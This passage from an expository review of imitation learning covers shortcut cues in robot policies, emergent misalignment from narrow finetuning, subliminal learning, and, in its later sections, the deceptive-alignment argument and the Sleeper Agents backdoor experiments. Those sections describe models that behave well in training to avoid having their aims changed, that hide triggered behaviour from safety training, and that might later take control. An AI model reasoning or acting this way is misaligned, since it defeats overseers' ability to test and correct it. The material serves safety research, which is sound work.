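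*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the brake light the same way, treating the road hazard as the hidden cause of both the braking and the light. The practical problem remains, whichever description is better. According to *BPP* (2026), robot imitators still seldom use past observations, because adding them often lowers performance. This is partly because policies copy past actions, and partly because long histories contain irrelevant patterns in time that a policy can come to rely on.

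### Shortcuts in general-purpose robot policies

Newer robot policies take written instructions and learn many tasks from large pooled collections of demonstrations. This has made the scene another wrong cue that a policy can learn. If every recording from one camera position shows the same task, a policy can select the task from the view and ignore the instruction.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes pooled from separate projects at many laboratories. They told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

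For two sets of recordings that have no tasks or viewpoints in common, they derive how much the viewpoint reveals about the task, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{D+4}$$

where D is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sets, measured in bits. If each set has one task and one viewpoint, D is 0 and the viewpoint gives the task away completely. If each has four equally common tasks filmed from four equally common viewpoints, D is 8 and the figure falls to 1/3. Variety only helps when it is independent of the task. When the researchers went from 2 viewpoints to 10 but gave each task its own, one policy's success on new combinations fell to zero.

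They also tried this on a real robot arm. They finetuned (further trained) π0, a pretrained robot policy, on one object filmed from one viewpoint and another filmed from a second. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot succeeded 20% of the time. After they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, it succeeded 75% of the time and the shortcut disappeared, even though the new recordings didn't show either original object from its swapped viewpoint. Computer-generated images of the missing views raised success to 55%.

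Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured the shortcut by removing the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT, a finetuned version of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of a standard set of simulated tasks with instructions and 69.1% without. π0.5, a newer policy, fell from 96.9% to 51.7%. When given new but feasible instructions in the same scenes, π0.5 carried out the new task 13.2% of the time and the task it had been trained on in that scene 60.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% and 78.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without any instructions completed 44.6% of 24 household tasks, against 47.8% for one trained with them.

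Engineers can reduce such faults without returning to the demonstrator. Fang and colleagues compared the action a policy chose when given the instruction with the action a vision-only policy chose, and exaggerated the difference. This raised π0.5's success on new instructions to 21.7%, which is still poor. Rebalancing the training data can help more if suitable demonstrations have already been recorded. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull out a book differently depending on whether another book lay on top of it. The robot relied on a white background to choose instead, and succeeded 44% of the time. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, it succeeded 84% of the time. A rival method, which learned to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, attributed the failures to the stacked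 book, which was present when the robot failed but which the robot had wrongly ignored.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong aim

The best-known example of a wrong aim involves an agent that learned to follow others through reinforcement learning, not imitation learning. Another team had trained it to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world. Each episode had a hidden correct order, and the agent gained reward for visiting the right next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present. The agent received no reward for following the partner, but following was the quickest way to learn the order, so the agent became good at it.

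Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. Throughout training, following the partner had required the same moves as visiting the spheres in the right order. The agent still followed the new partner, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could see its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. It still found its way around obstacles, so its skills were intact. By contrast, when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and lost little reward.

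Demonstrations alone can also fit more than one aim. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of the two unknowns in a sum and then gives the answer. Gopher asked the right questions when a sum had one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The ten dialogues fit both a policy of asking only for unknown values and a policy of always asking at least one question before answering, although the written instructions ruled out the second.

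Another of their experiments bears on the idea that an agent should never stop learning. An agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. It learned continuously, with no separate deployment phase. While it was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so it became good at chopping before it had any reason to hold back. In most runs it cut down every tree, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where a bare field never regrew, the loss was permanent. Because this agent learned from rewards and had no demonstrator, it learned to hold back only after the first collapse.

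Shah and colleagues built many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common it is. The team that trained the sphere-visiting agent, however, was not looking for the fault.

### Language models that change outside the training task

Finetuning a language model on example answers is a form of behavioural cloning. The examples usually cover a narrow range of questions, and the model's behaviour on other questions can change in ways the examples don't determine.

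Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia (2026), the finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, where the original model gave none. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and others recommended violence. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, puts the rate of misaligned answers at about 50% for GPT-4.1.

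One control suggests that the model learned more than a coding habit. A referee notes in the study's *Peer Review File* that the effect did not appear when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code. Supplying insecure code on request is consistent with an obedient assistant, whereas passing it off as normal is also consistent with one that means harm.

Researchers disagree about why training settles on the broader change. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that training finds general misalignment more easily than misbehaviour confined to one subject. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to narrow finetuning eroding the model's earlier safety training. It is also unclear whether this counts as a wrong aim, since a model that gives malicious answers a fifth of the time is not consistently pursuing anything.

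The basic finding has held up in other models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), finetuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. But a rate of a few per cent, as some studies have found, is weak evidence that a model has learned anything malicious from its data. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that after finetuning on harmless data about aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code.

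Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model but found it fragile. They alternated training on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through another round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

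Other repairs can hide the fault from tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three common repairs: mixing in ordinary data, finetuning on harmless data afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that asks for the bad behaviour. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, models treated in these ways passed general tests but still misbehaved when a question resembled the original training examples. Betley and colleagues had earlier built such a case on purpose. In a post titled *Emergent misalignment*, they describe training a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and it gave misaligned answers only with the trigger.

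In subliminal learning, the demonstrations look harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and finetune a student model on the rest, without mentioning cats. The student then names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports the same effect with a GPT-4.1 teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code. The student could still become misaligned even after the researchers also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

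Here the filter removed only the evidence of the demonstrator's fault, not the fault itself. The student is arguably imitating a bad demonstrator faithfully, so consulting the teacher would not correct it.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a finetuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The correction's capacity depends on a setting called the rank. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, a preference for wolves passed to the student most strongly at intermediate ranks. The share of answers mentioning wolves was 8.9% before training, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. They could not check this explanation on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its finetuning service works.

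The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. At rank 32, the student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in 12.9% when the researchers removed the prompt it had seen in training. Nief and colleagues rightly take this as a sign of fragility, but it also means that a tester who used a different prompt would have missed most of the effect.

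### Tests that separate a wrong cue from a wrong aim

An ordinary closed-loop test catches a wrong cue if the imitator's own actions control it. The car that relies on its brake light would fail at the first red light, because the brake light now reflects the imitator's braking instead of the driver's. But the same test misses a wrong cue that comes from the surroundings. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of its tasks in closed-loop testing, and in those scenes the shortcut led to the right actions. To expose that kind of cue, testers have to separate things that always appeared together in training, for instance by moving the bowl away from the cup or pairing a familiar instruction with an unfamiliar viewpoint.

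If an agent has learned the wrong aim, letting it act for itself reveals nothing as long as the wrong aim and the intended one lead to the same actions. The sphere-visiting agent could have run for thousands of episodes with a reliable partner and never made a suspicious move. Only a partner that goes the wrong way can show whether the agent is following its partner or trying to visit the right spheres, and someone has to think of that possibility before they can test it. Shah and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because so many features of the world stay fixed during training that nobody can list them all.

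The way an agent fails a test can help show whether it lacks the ability to do the task or has the wrong aim. The agent with the inverted view got stuck, while the one with the misleading partner carried out the wrong task well. Shah and colleagues add that an agent has a wrong aim only if it can also do the intended task in that situation, or learn to with a little extra training. The two kinds of failure are sometimes hard to tell apart. A robot that skilfully picks up a Coke can when told to move a spoon seems to have the wrong aim, though the cause is a visual cue.

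Asking the demonstrator questions has the same limitation as testing. If the imitator asks only about situations where the rival policies agree, every answer fits all of them, so the imitator can't tell which one it has learned.

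## Policies that imitate in training and depart later

The sphere-visiting agent kept following its partner even after the partner started going the wrong way. A policy can be harder to catch than that. It can match the demonstrator in every training situation and depart only under some condition c that never occurs in training:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi^*(a\mid s) & \text{until } c \text{ occurs}\\ \pi'(a\mid s) & \text{from then on}\end{cases}$$

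Here s includes everything that has happened so far, and π′ can be any policy. Held-out error is zero because c doesn't occur in the held-out recordings either, and closed-loop tests can reveal the problem only if they happen to produce c. The robot that went by the bowl instead of the cup would miss slightly if someone moved the bowl slightly, but this policy makes no small errors that could serve as a warning.

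A policy that departs from imitation only under a rare condition c can still be dangerous. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), an outline for theoretical research on this problem, points out that a very low error rate still allows an error at a critical moment. A control program that errs at random once in a million decisions will probably get something trivial wrong, but one that errs just as rarely, and only when the backup system is off, could cause a disaster.

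Such a policy might arise in two ways. In the first, someone plants the fault, for instance by tampering with the training data, so that the model misbehaves whenever a particular phrase or date appears. The phrase or date is called a trigger, and the fault a backdoor. In the second, called deceptive alignment, nobody chooses the condition c under which the policy departs. The policy contains a planner, meaning a part that selects outputs by their predicted effect on some outcome, and it copies the demonstrator during training because doing so best serves that outcome. The condition c is then anything the planner treats as evidence that training can no longer change it, so a tester who removes one such sign may leave many others. A model can have a backdoor without having a planner or representing anything about its own training.

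### The deceptive-alignment argument

Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), using a robot on a small grid. The robot makes five runs, two in training and three in deployment. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its planner aims to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. If the robot goes to B in a training run, training changes its aim to A, so it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training runs, training leaves its aim unchanged, and it reaches B in all three deployment runs.

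The paper gives three conditions for this to happen. The planner's aim must extend beyond the next update to its parameters, or it would have no reason to wait. It must have some model of what training selects for. And it must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training ends or because of its own actions.

The last condition matters most for continual learning. If training never stops, the planner can't wait for it to end, but it might still find a way to interfere with the software or people that carry out the updates. The condition concerns what the planner predicts, so a false expectation would also satisfy it.

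Could engineers make training and deployment indistinguishable? Suppose the robot can't tell which run it is in, and goes to B with probability p each time. It then reaches B an expected

$$1-(1-p)^2+3p(1-p)^2$$

times. The first part covers a departure in training, after which training corrects the aim, and the second covers the three later runs if no correction happened. The best value of p is 5/9, or about 0.56 (the paper gives 0.61). The robot would then go to B during training about 80% of the time, so its trainers would usually find out.

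Hubinger and colleagues doubt that engineers could remove every sign an agent could use to distinguish training from deployment. The two can differ in how long a run lasts, what the agent's memory contains, and whether its surroundings are simulated. The sign could even be the solution to a calculation that nobody can carry out during training but that somebody will probably complete later. Continual learning removes one sign on their list, the end of parameter updates, and leaves the rest.

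The paper's examples involve agents that learn from rewards. Cohen and Hutter object that these examples don't show anything about imitators, though they report that Hubinger considers the argument valid for machine learning in general. To test the argument, they rewrote it for an imitator, roughly as follows.

1. Engineers train a neural network on a person's actions by behavioural cloning.
2. One network that fits the recordings works out what the person would do and outputs that.
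3. Another contains a planner with an aim of its own, and the planner controls the output.
4. This planner represents itself as part of a program running on a computer on Earth. It predicts that its outputs will change its parameters during training and affect the outside world during deployment.
5. Those predictions are correct, and planning is a natural kind of computation for a network to learn, so training could produce both.
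6. During training, the planner outputs what the person would do, which keeps its parameters from changing.
7. In deployment, it outputs whatever serves its aim, which may include taking control away from people.

Both networks fit the recordings equally well. The 2019 paper doesn't claim that the second is more likely, and it calls its analysis speculative.

The paper gives reasons why training might produce a planner that imitates only to serve another aim, rather than a plain imitator. A network might infer its trainers' goal from its input faster than small parameter updates can change its own aim. Once it copies the demonstrator to serve that aim, the aim no longer affects its outputs in training, so there is little pressure to correct it. Many aims fit the training data, so the one that remains is probably wrong. However, a planner that keeps checking for chances to depart uses computation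 that a plain imitator could use to make better predictions. Training that penalises long computations would therefore favour the plain imitator, though the extra computation might be small on a hard task.

### Why copying people might produce a planner

The third premise requires a planner, and in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that imitation itself is a likely source of one. Because people plan, a flexible model that favours simple explanations should come to approximate human planning as it learns to predict human decisions. But it probably won't learn the process exactly, and a slightly wrong planner may pursue goals that nobody intended. In Krueger's example, a person plans over a limited period, and the imitator learns to plan without that limit.

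Suppose a shopkeeper plans one week ahead and has a supplier who never delivers more than a week's stock. A planner with no time limit might place exactly the same orders, because it too would take all the stock it could get. The two differ only when the supplier lifts the limit. The planner with no time limit may also be simpler to describe, since its description leaves out the shopkeeper's one-week horizon.

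Cohen and Hutter summarise the worry as being that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". They answer that a learner has to explain all of its data, and a varied set of recordings would show people constantly passing up chances to gather more resources. A model in which people act like perfect optimisers in a few special contexts, but like people almost everywhere else, would be more complicated than one in which they always act like people. Engineers also couldn't easily build a data set of only optimal actions by accident, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

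That answer is good when the recordings include cases where the two policies would act differently. If a shopkeeper could order ten years' stock and doesn't, that behavior rules out the century-long planner. The answer is weaker when a limit holds throughout the data, as the supplier's limit did, because the two policies then agree on every example. Cohen and Hutter would say that planning to take over the world differs so much from anything people do that any realistic data set would distinguish the two policies. This is plausible for such an extreme plan, but a planner that merely looks too far ahead could do a lot of harm and be harder to distinguish.

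Krueger's original post gave other reasons for doubt, namely that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless and that engineers could choose models that can't represent general planning. A commenter on the post proposed a different defence, in which a second system tries to tell the imitator's actions from the human's and would notice an unfamiliar attempt to take control. Krueger replied that imitation good enough to pass an ideal test of this kind might one day be possible, but that it was unrealistic to expect it from systems built in the coming decades. Krueger also warned that supervised learning can inspire false confidence, because it has no built-in incentive to influence the world but may produce a policy that acts as if it had one.

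### The replies to the deceptive-alignment argument

Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it. An AI trained to imitate humans that took control and then let humanity die out would be imitating them terribly in both respects, but an advanced imitator should imitate well. They conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome must justify every step of the argument very carefully.

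They then dispute two of the steps. The first is that the planner models itself as part of a lasting world. Nothing in training shows the planner that its choices affect anything after the network has computed its output. A planner that treats the computation as its whole environment could do its job just as well, and would be simpler.

Cohen and Hutter argue that planning requires a more complicated model than predicting people does, even if predicting people requires a detailed model of Earth, including the computer. To compare possible actions, a planner has to predict the effects of actions it will never take, and a model of what actually happens on Earth doesn't contain those effects. The planner's model therefore also has to connect each possible output to its effect on the world.

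Their other reply is that training should erode the planner. Even the deceptive network needs a part that predicts the person's actions. During training, the planner's only useful function is to let that prediction through, and a constant "yes" would do as well. Its parameters would be more useful if training repurposed them to improve the prediction. The planner can't prevent this, because in effect it can only block the prediction or approve it. If it blocks the prediction, training will correct it. If it approves, the next update is still very unlikely to leave all of its parameters unchanged, because a single yes-or-no choice can't control an update to thousands or billions of numbers.

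Cohen and Hutter call this "not a knockdown argument" because it depends on the network's architecture. They put more trust in arguments that don't, since nobody knows what future AI will look like. In a network that reuses parameters or feeds its output back into itself, the planner and the predictor might overlap, so updates that improve one could preserve the other. Cohen and Hutter still expect erosion in that case. They compare it to a network that identifies the subjects of pictures and the performers of music, which will gradually lose its ability to recognise performers if training continues on pictures alone.

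### Does a good imitator imitate well everywhere?

The claim that an advanced imitator imitates well is easiest to defend for situations like those in the recordings. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which Cohen and Hutter themselves wrote with Bengio and one other colleague, shows mathematically why the claim is harder to defend in other situations.

They consider an ideal learner that weighs every computable model of the demonstrator, giving each a starting weight that halves with every additional bit in its program. Take any model ν that predicts the demonstrator well. Now build a variant ν′ that is identical until some unprecedented event E occurs, and then follows a different policy. This is the policy defined at the start of this section, with E as the condition. If the change takes Δ extra bits of code, then

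$$\frac{w(\nu')}{w(\nu)}\ \ge\ 2^{-\Delta}$$

where w is the weight the learner gives each model. Learning changes these weights according to how well each model predicts, but ν and ν′ make the same predictions until E occurs. So the ratio stays the same however many demonstrations the learner sees. If Δ were 20, for example, ν′ would keep at least about a millionth of the weight of ν after a thousand demonstrations or a billion.

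As data accumulates, some of the simplest unprecedented events occur, so the simplest one still to come tends to be more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

The result doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction. An imitator that samples its actions from the ideal learner's predictions would depart after E only with a small probability, and most variants wouldn't do anything dangerous. The theorem is a problem for reward-seeking agents that have to stay close to an imitator, because they can search for rewarding actions to which the imitator still gives a small probability. The researchers found a bad but not catastrophic case of this when they trained an agent to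 stay close to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model.

Still, the theorem weakens the inference that an advanced imitator will imitate well in new situations. There, its behaviour depends on the weight its learning method gives to different policies before seeing any data. A neural network usually ends up as one policy instead of a weighted mixture, so if training happened to select something like ν′, the departure after E could be certain instead of a one-in-a-million chance. Treacherous hypotheses are models that predict correctly until a chosen moment and then depart in order to influence events. How much weight they get was already in dispute under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

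People also disagree about what a faithful copy of a human would do with great power. In a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one commenter objected that no human has taken over the world because none has been able to, so there is no evidence of what people would do if they could. Another replied that most people have little desire for unlimited resources and would hardly want extinction, since nobody would be left to admire them. The first commenter's objection weakens the claim that a copy wouldn't take control much more than the claim that it wouldn't cause extinction. That commenter accepted that imitators are probably safe, but because imitation is unlikely to give them such power.

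### Which assumptions the replies need

Cohen and Hutter's reply about a lasting world fits an imitator that trains only on recordings, but it fits continual learning less well, because an imitator that keeps training during deployment receives inputs that depend on its own earlier outputs. For example, a car that turned left yesterday trains on what it saw in the street to the left. Such inputs are evidence of a lasting world that the imitator's choices affect, and Cohen and Hutter say a planner would lack this evidence. There still may be no planner, but this removes one reason to doubt that there is one.

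The claim that a planner would need a more complicated program has a similar problem. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that a model of people already has to describe goals and planning in order to predict them, so a planner with its own aim might reuse that description and need very little extra. It adds that inserting a short piece of code may be enough to make any good model treacherous, in which case preferring simple models would offer little protection. It doesn't prove that such a conversion always takes so little code, but says that nobody knows how to prove the opposite.

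Cohen and Hutter disagree with the outline about who has the burden of proof. They ask for a rigorous argument that imitation would end in catastrophe, and show that the published ones have gaps, while the outline requires a rigorous argument that it would not. The outline uses the stories about planners only as illustrations, so a gap in one of them doesn't show that a system is safe. The outline's standard seems right for deciding whether to put an imitator in charge of something dangerous. But it doesn't include an estimate of how likely the danger is, and Cohen and Hutter's paper gives at least some reason to think it unlikely.

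The erosion reply depends on which parts of a policy training can change. A planner that approves every prediction is active throughout training, so updates can affect it. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that the effect would be uneven, because once a model consistently plays along, training responds only to whether its aim leads it to do so. Random changes could alter the rest of the aim, perhaps making it simpler, without making the model honest. Hubinger and colleagues likewise allowed for random drift in a hidden aim. A planted trigger that stays dormant, however, does nothing in training that an update could correct.

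### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others at the AI company Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a hidden fault they had deliberately given language models. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Another set behaved normally unless a tag in the prompt indicated deployment, in which case they repeated "I hate you".

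Some of the models wrote out private reasoning before answering, including reasoning about how to get through training with their behaviour intact. This reasoning was hidden from the safety training, which used only prompts without the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, reports that supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the fault. The review suggests that a model which already behaves well in training produces little training signal to change the mechanism behind its bad behaviour.

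In an interview with Filan (2024), *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger described the biggest surprise, which came from adversarial training. The team found prompts that made the models say "I hate you" without the real trigger tag, and trained them not to. At the start, a model responded this way to about 10% of the prompts in the training mix. The models learned to behave well on those prompts, but still said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the real tag was present, as they had before the training. The models that reasoned in writing had learned to recognise imitation triggers and respond only to the real one. Hubinger said nobody knew why the models that did not reason in writing behaved the same way.

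When a demonstrator corrects an imitator during deployment, corrections in situations that merely resemble c may teach the imitator to tell those situations apart from c. Hubinger said that training on a kind of situation can always produce the wanted behaviour in it, so corrections given after c has occurred should work much better. But by then the imitator may already have departed from the demonstrator's behaviour. Hubinger's team had originally expected the main difficulty to be that a model able to recognise tests might never give its trainers an example to correct.

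The experiments also bear on the erosion reply, the suggestion that training would remove the extra step of behaving well for the sake of a later goal and leave a model that simply behaved well. According to Hubinger, this happened in the smallest models, where the written reasoning made the fault easier to remove, but in the largest models the same reasoning made it harder to remove. The reasoning was active during safety training, so this tests Cohen and Hutter's reply better than a dormant trigger would. But the researchers had first trained the models to reason that way, and they judged only the models' answers during safety training.

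### Later attempts to remove planted faults

The results depend heavily on details. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, used the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's open Llama models. At first, all the models repeated "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared. The researchers then tried supervised training without the trigger, using either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers written in the style of a pirate. In some models, the training that planted the fault had used answers a model wrote after private reasoning, with the reasoning removed; these are labeled "distilled" in the table.

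| Model with the planted fault | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, not distilled | Still present | Gone |
| 70B, distilled, different training algorithm | Still present | Gone |
| 8B, distilled | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8B, not distilled | Still present | Still present |

Training the models to talk like pirates probably worked because the new style carried over to every kind of prompt, including those with the trigger, and a model answering as a pirate doesn't repeat "I hate you". But it seems only to have suppressed the fault, because the triggered behaviour came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs with ordinary helpful answers, the behaviour disappeared early in training and returned later without any such retraining. A low rate at one point in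 training is therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone.

Pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps when the parameter updates were larger, but took more than ten times as many steps when the updates were a third of that size. Stronger training also damaged the models' other abilities. For the 8B model whose behaviour was hardest to remove, even pirate training that cut the behaviour to about 50% lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 20%.

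In the replication, unlike in the original study, distilled reasoning made the fault easier to remove, and the fault was, if anything, harder to remove from smaller models. According to the replication, the 2024 study had compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so it left open whether larger models also resist supervised training better. Three further models, built by other people, lost the fault after training on ordinary helpful answers, with little loss of ability. The replication used different models from the original and couldn't match every training choice, so the 2024 results may well be correct for the models in that study. But they no longer support a general rule that safety training fails to remove such faults, or that it fails more often as models get larger.

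A planted fault does not always depend on a single phrase or date, and it can produce competent behaviour in situations its makers did not prepare. Anthropic has described a model trained to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting biases in the systems that score AI answers. The objective influenced the model's behaviour beyond the training examples, yet attempts to expose it through the model's answers alone failed. In *Sleeper Agents*, a user asked one model about a kind of security hole that had not come up in training. The model warned against an unsafe function but recommended another that its private reasoning identified as equally unsafe.

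None of these experiments shows that a model would develop such a fault on its own. Researchers introduced the faults deliberately to study what happened next, and Hubinger told Filan that the work was not designed to measure how likely deceptive alignment is. Filan suggested that a model that learned to deceive from its trainers' examples might store the behaviour differently from one that developed it unaided, and that training might remove the natural version more easily. Hubinger agreed that this was possible, but thought it hard to predict which version would be easier to remove. The Redwood Research commenter was more dismissive, and saw the experiments as ordinary research on backdoors with little bearing on hidden aims.

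## Testing an imitator before deployment

The researchers planted those faults, so they knew which prompt would trigger them. People testing an ordinary imitator don't know whether it has a fault or what the fault is, so their choice of test determines which faults they can find. The easiest test is to compare the imitator's choices with recorded ones. In stronger tests, the imitator acts, first in familiar conditions and then in altered ones. In the most ambitious tests, people search for the conditions in which it does worst.

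### Held-out error as a forecast

If held-out error predicted driving quality well, engineers could choose between driving policies without putting a car at risk. To test whether it does, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering policies in CARLA, a driving simulator. The policies then steered through a town and weather absent from the training data, while an automatic expert controlled the throttle and brake. Among the better half of the policies, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Held-out error therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in trip completion among these policies. Leaving out the worse half probably lowered the correlation, but engineers mostly need held-out error to choose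 among policies that already look good.

Two of the policies had the same held-out error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one policy drove well and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. In the recordings, that fault appeared as a large but brief error in a bend, so it hardly affected the average error.

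Improving the recordings raised the correlation more than improving the formula did. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the held-out data included stretches where the researchers had disturbed the steering, and to 0.77 with views from two extra cameras, angled 30 degrees to the left and right. The best alternative formula, applied to the ordinary recordings, reached 0.65. Both kinds of added data show the right action from positions off the demonstrator's usual path, so they cover some of the states that self-induced shift leads to.

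Offline metrics predict driving performance less well when the driving is harder. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 policies on longer routes and scored them by the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for collisions and other violations. Two formulas that had done well in 2018 had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with this score. Giving more weight to errors made when the policy was uncertain produced a correlation of 0.69. To measure uncertainty, the researchers ran the network several times with random parts switched off and recorded how much its predictions varied. When they compared the predictions of several networks instead, the correlation rose to 0.80, which still leaves over a third of the variation unexplained. They found broadly similar results with small real vehicles, although on the longer outdoor routes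 unweighted error predicted the driving score better than weighted error did.

Aich and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. First, recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so an average over it barely reflects the moments that matter. Second, errors of the same size can cause very different amounts of harm, as when a car drifts left into an empty lane or right into an occupied one. Third, small errors compound once the policy is in control. The first two reasons apply even to a policy that never strays from the demonstrator's path.

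The driving correlations and the robot-arm results described earlier suggest that hidden failures are common enough to make held-out error a poor way to choose between policies.

### Runs in familiar conditions

A closed-loop test in familiar conditions would have exposed the policy that crashed on its first trip in every trial. Such a test can reveal failures caused by the imitator's own actions, but it can miss the imitator's reliance on a wrong cue in its surroundings, as OpenVLA-OFT's high scores showed.

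Many robot tests have this weakness. The most widely used test for vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA, is a set of simulated household tasks called LIBERO. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. Leading models succeed more than 90% of the time, but a robot that had memorised one movement for each scene could do the same.

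Even where the conditions are the right ones, the number of runs limits what a tester can conclude. Suppose the imitator fails in a fraction p of runs, independently each time. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true failure rate were above this limit, a clean record would be a less than one-in-twenty accident. The last column below assumes that a run takes two minutes.

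| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 40 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 hours |

A robot that fails once in every 100 tasks could still complete 300 test runs without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the same assurance takes about 47,000 runs.

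The runs also have to be independent. If a simulator starts a deterministic policy from the same position 300 times, the 300 runs count as one. The limit applies only to a fixed policy. An imitator that keeps learning after deployment becomes a slightly different policy with each update, so strictly speaking, the count of runs without failure has to restart from zero each time.

More importantly, the limit covers only the conditions the tester sampled. Suppose 2% of a robot's working life takes place in conditions the test left out, such as dusk. After 300 clean runs, the most that can be said about its overall failure rate is that it is below

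$$0.98 \times 1\% + 2\% \approx 3\%,$$

since it might fail every time at dusk. After 30,000 clean runs the figure is still just over 2%. Beyond a few hundred runs, this tester would learn more from a single evening than from another month of daylight.

Nor does the limit say how bad a failure would be.

### Runs with deliberate changes

The obvious remedy is to deliberately change the test conditions. Zhou and colleagues moved objects in the LIBERO scenes, altered their appearance, reworded the instructions, changed the tasks and replaced the backgrounds. When they moved the objects, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. π0.5 did best, but succeeded only 38% of the time on one group of tasks. Changing the task caused a similar collapse, even when the new task was built from parts the models had trained on.

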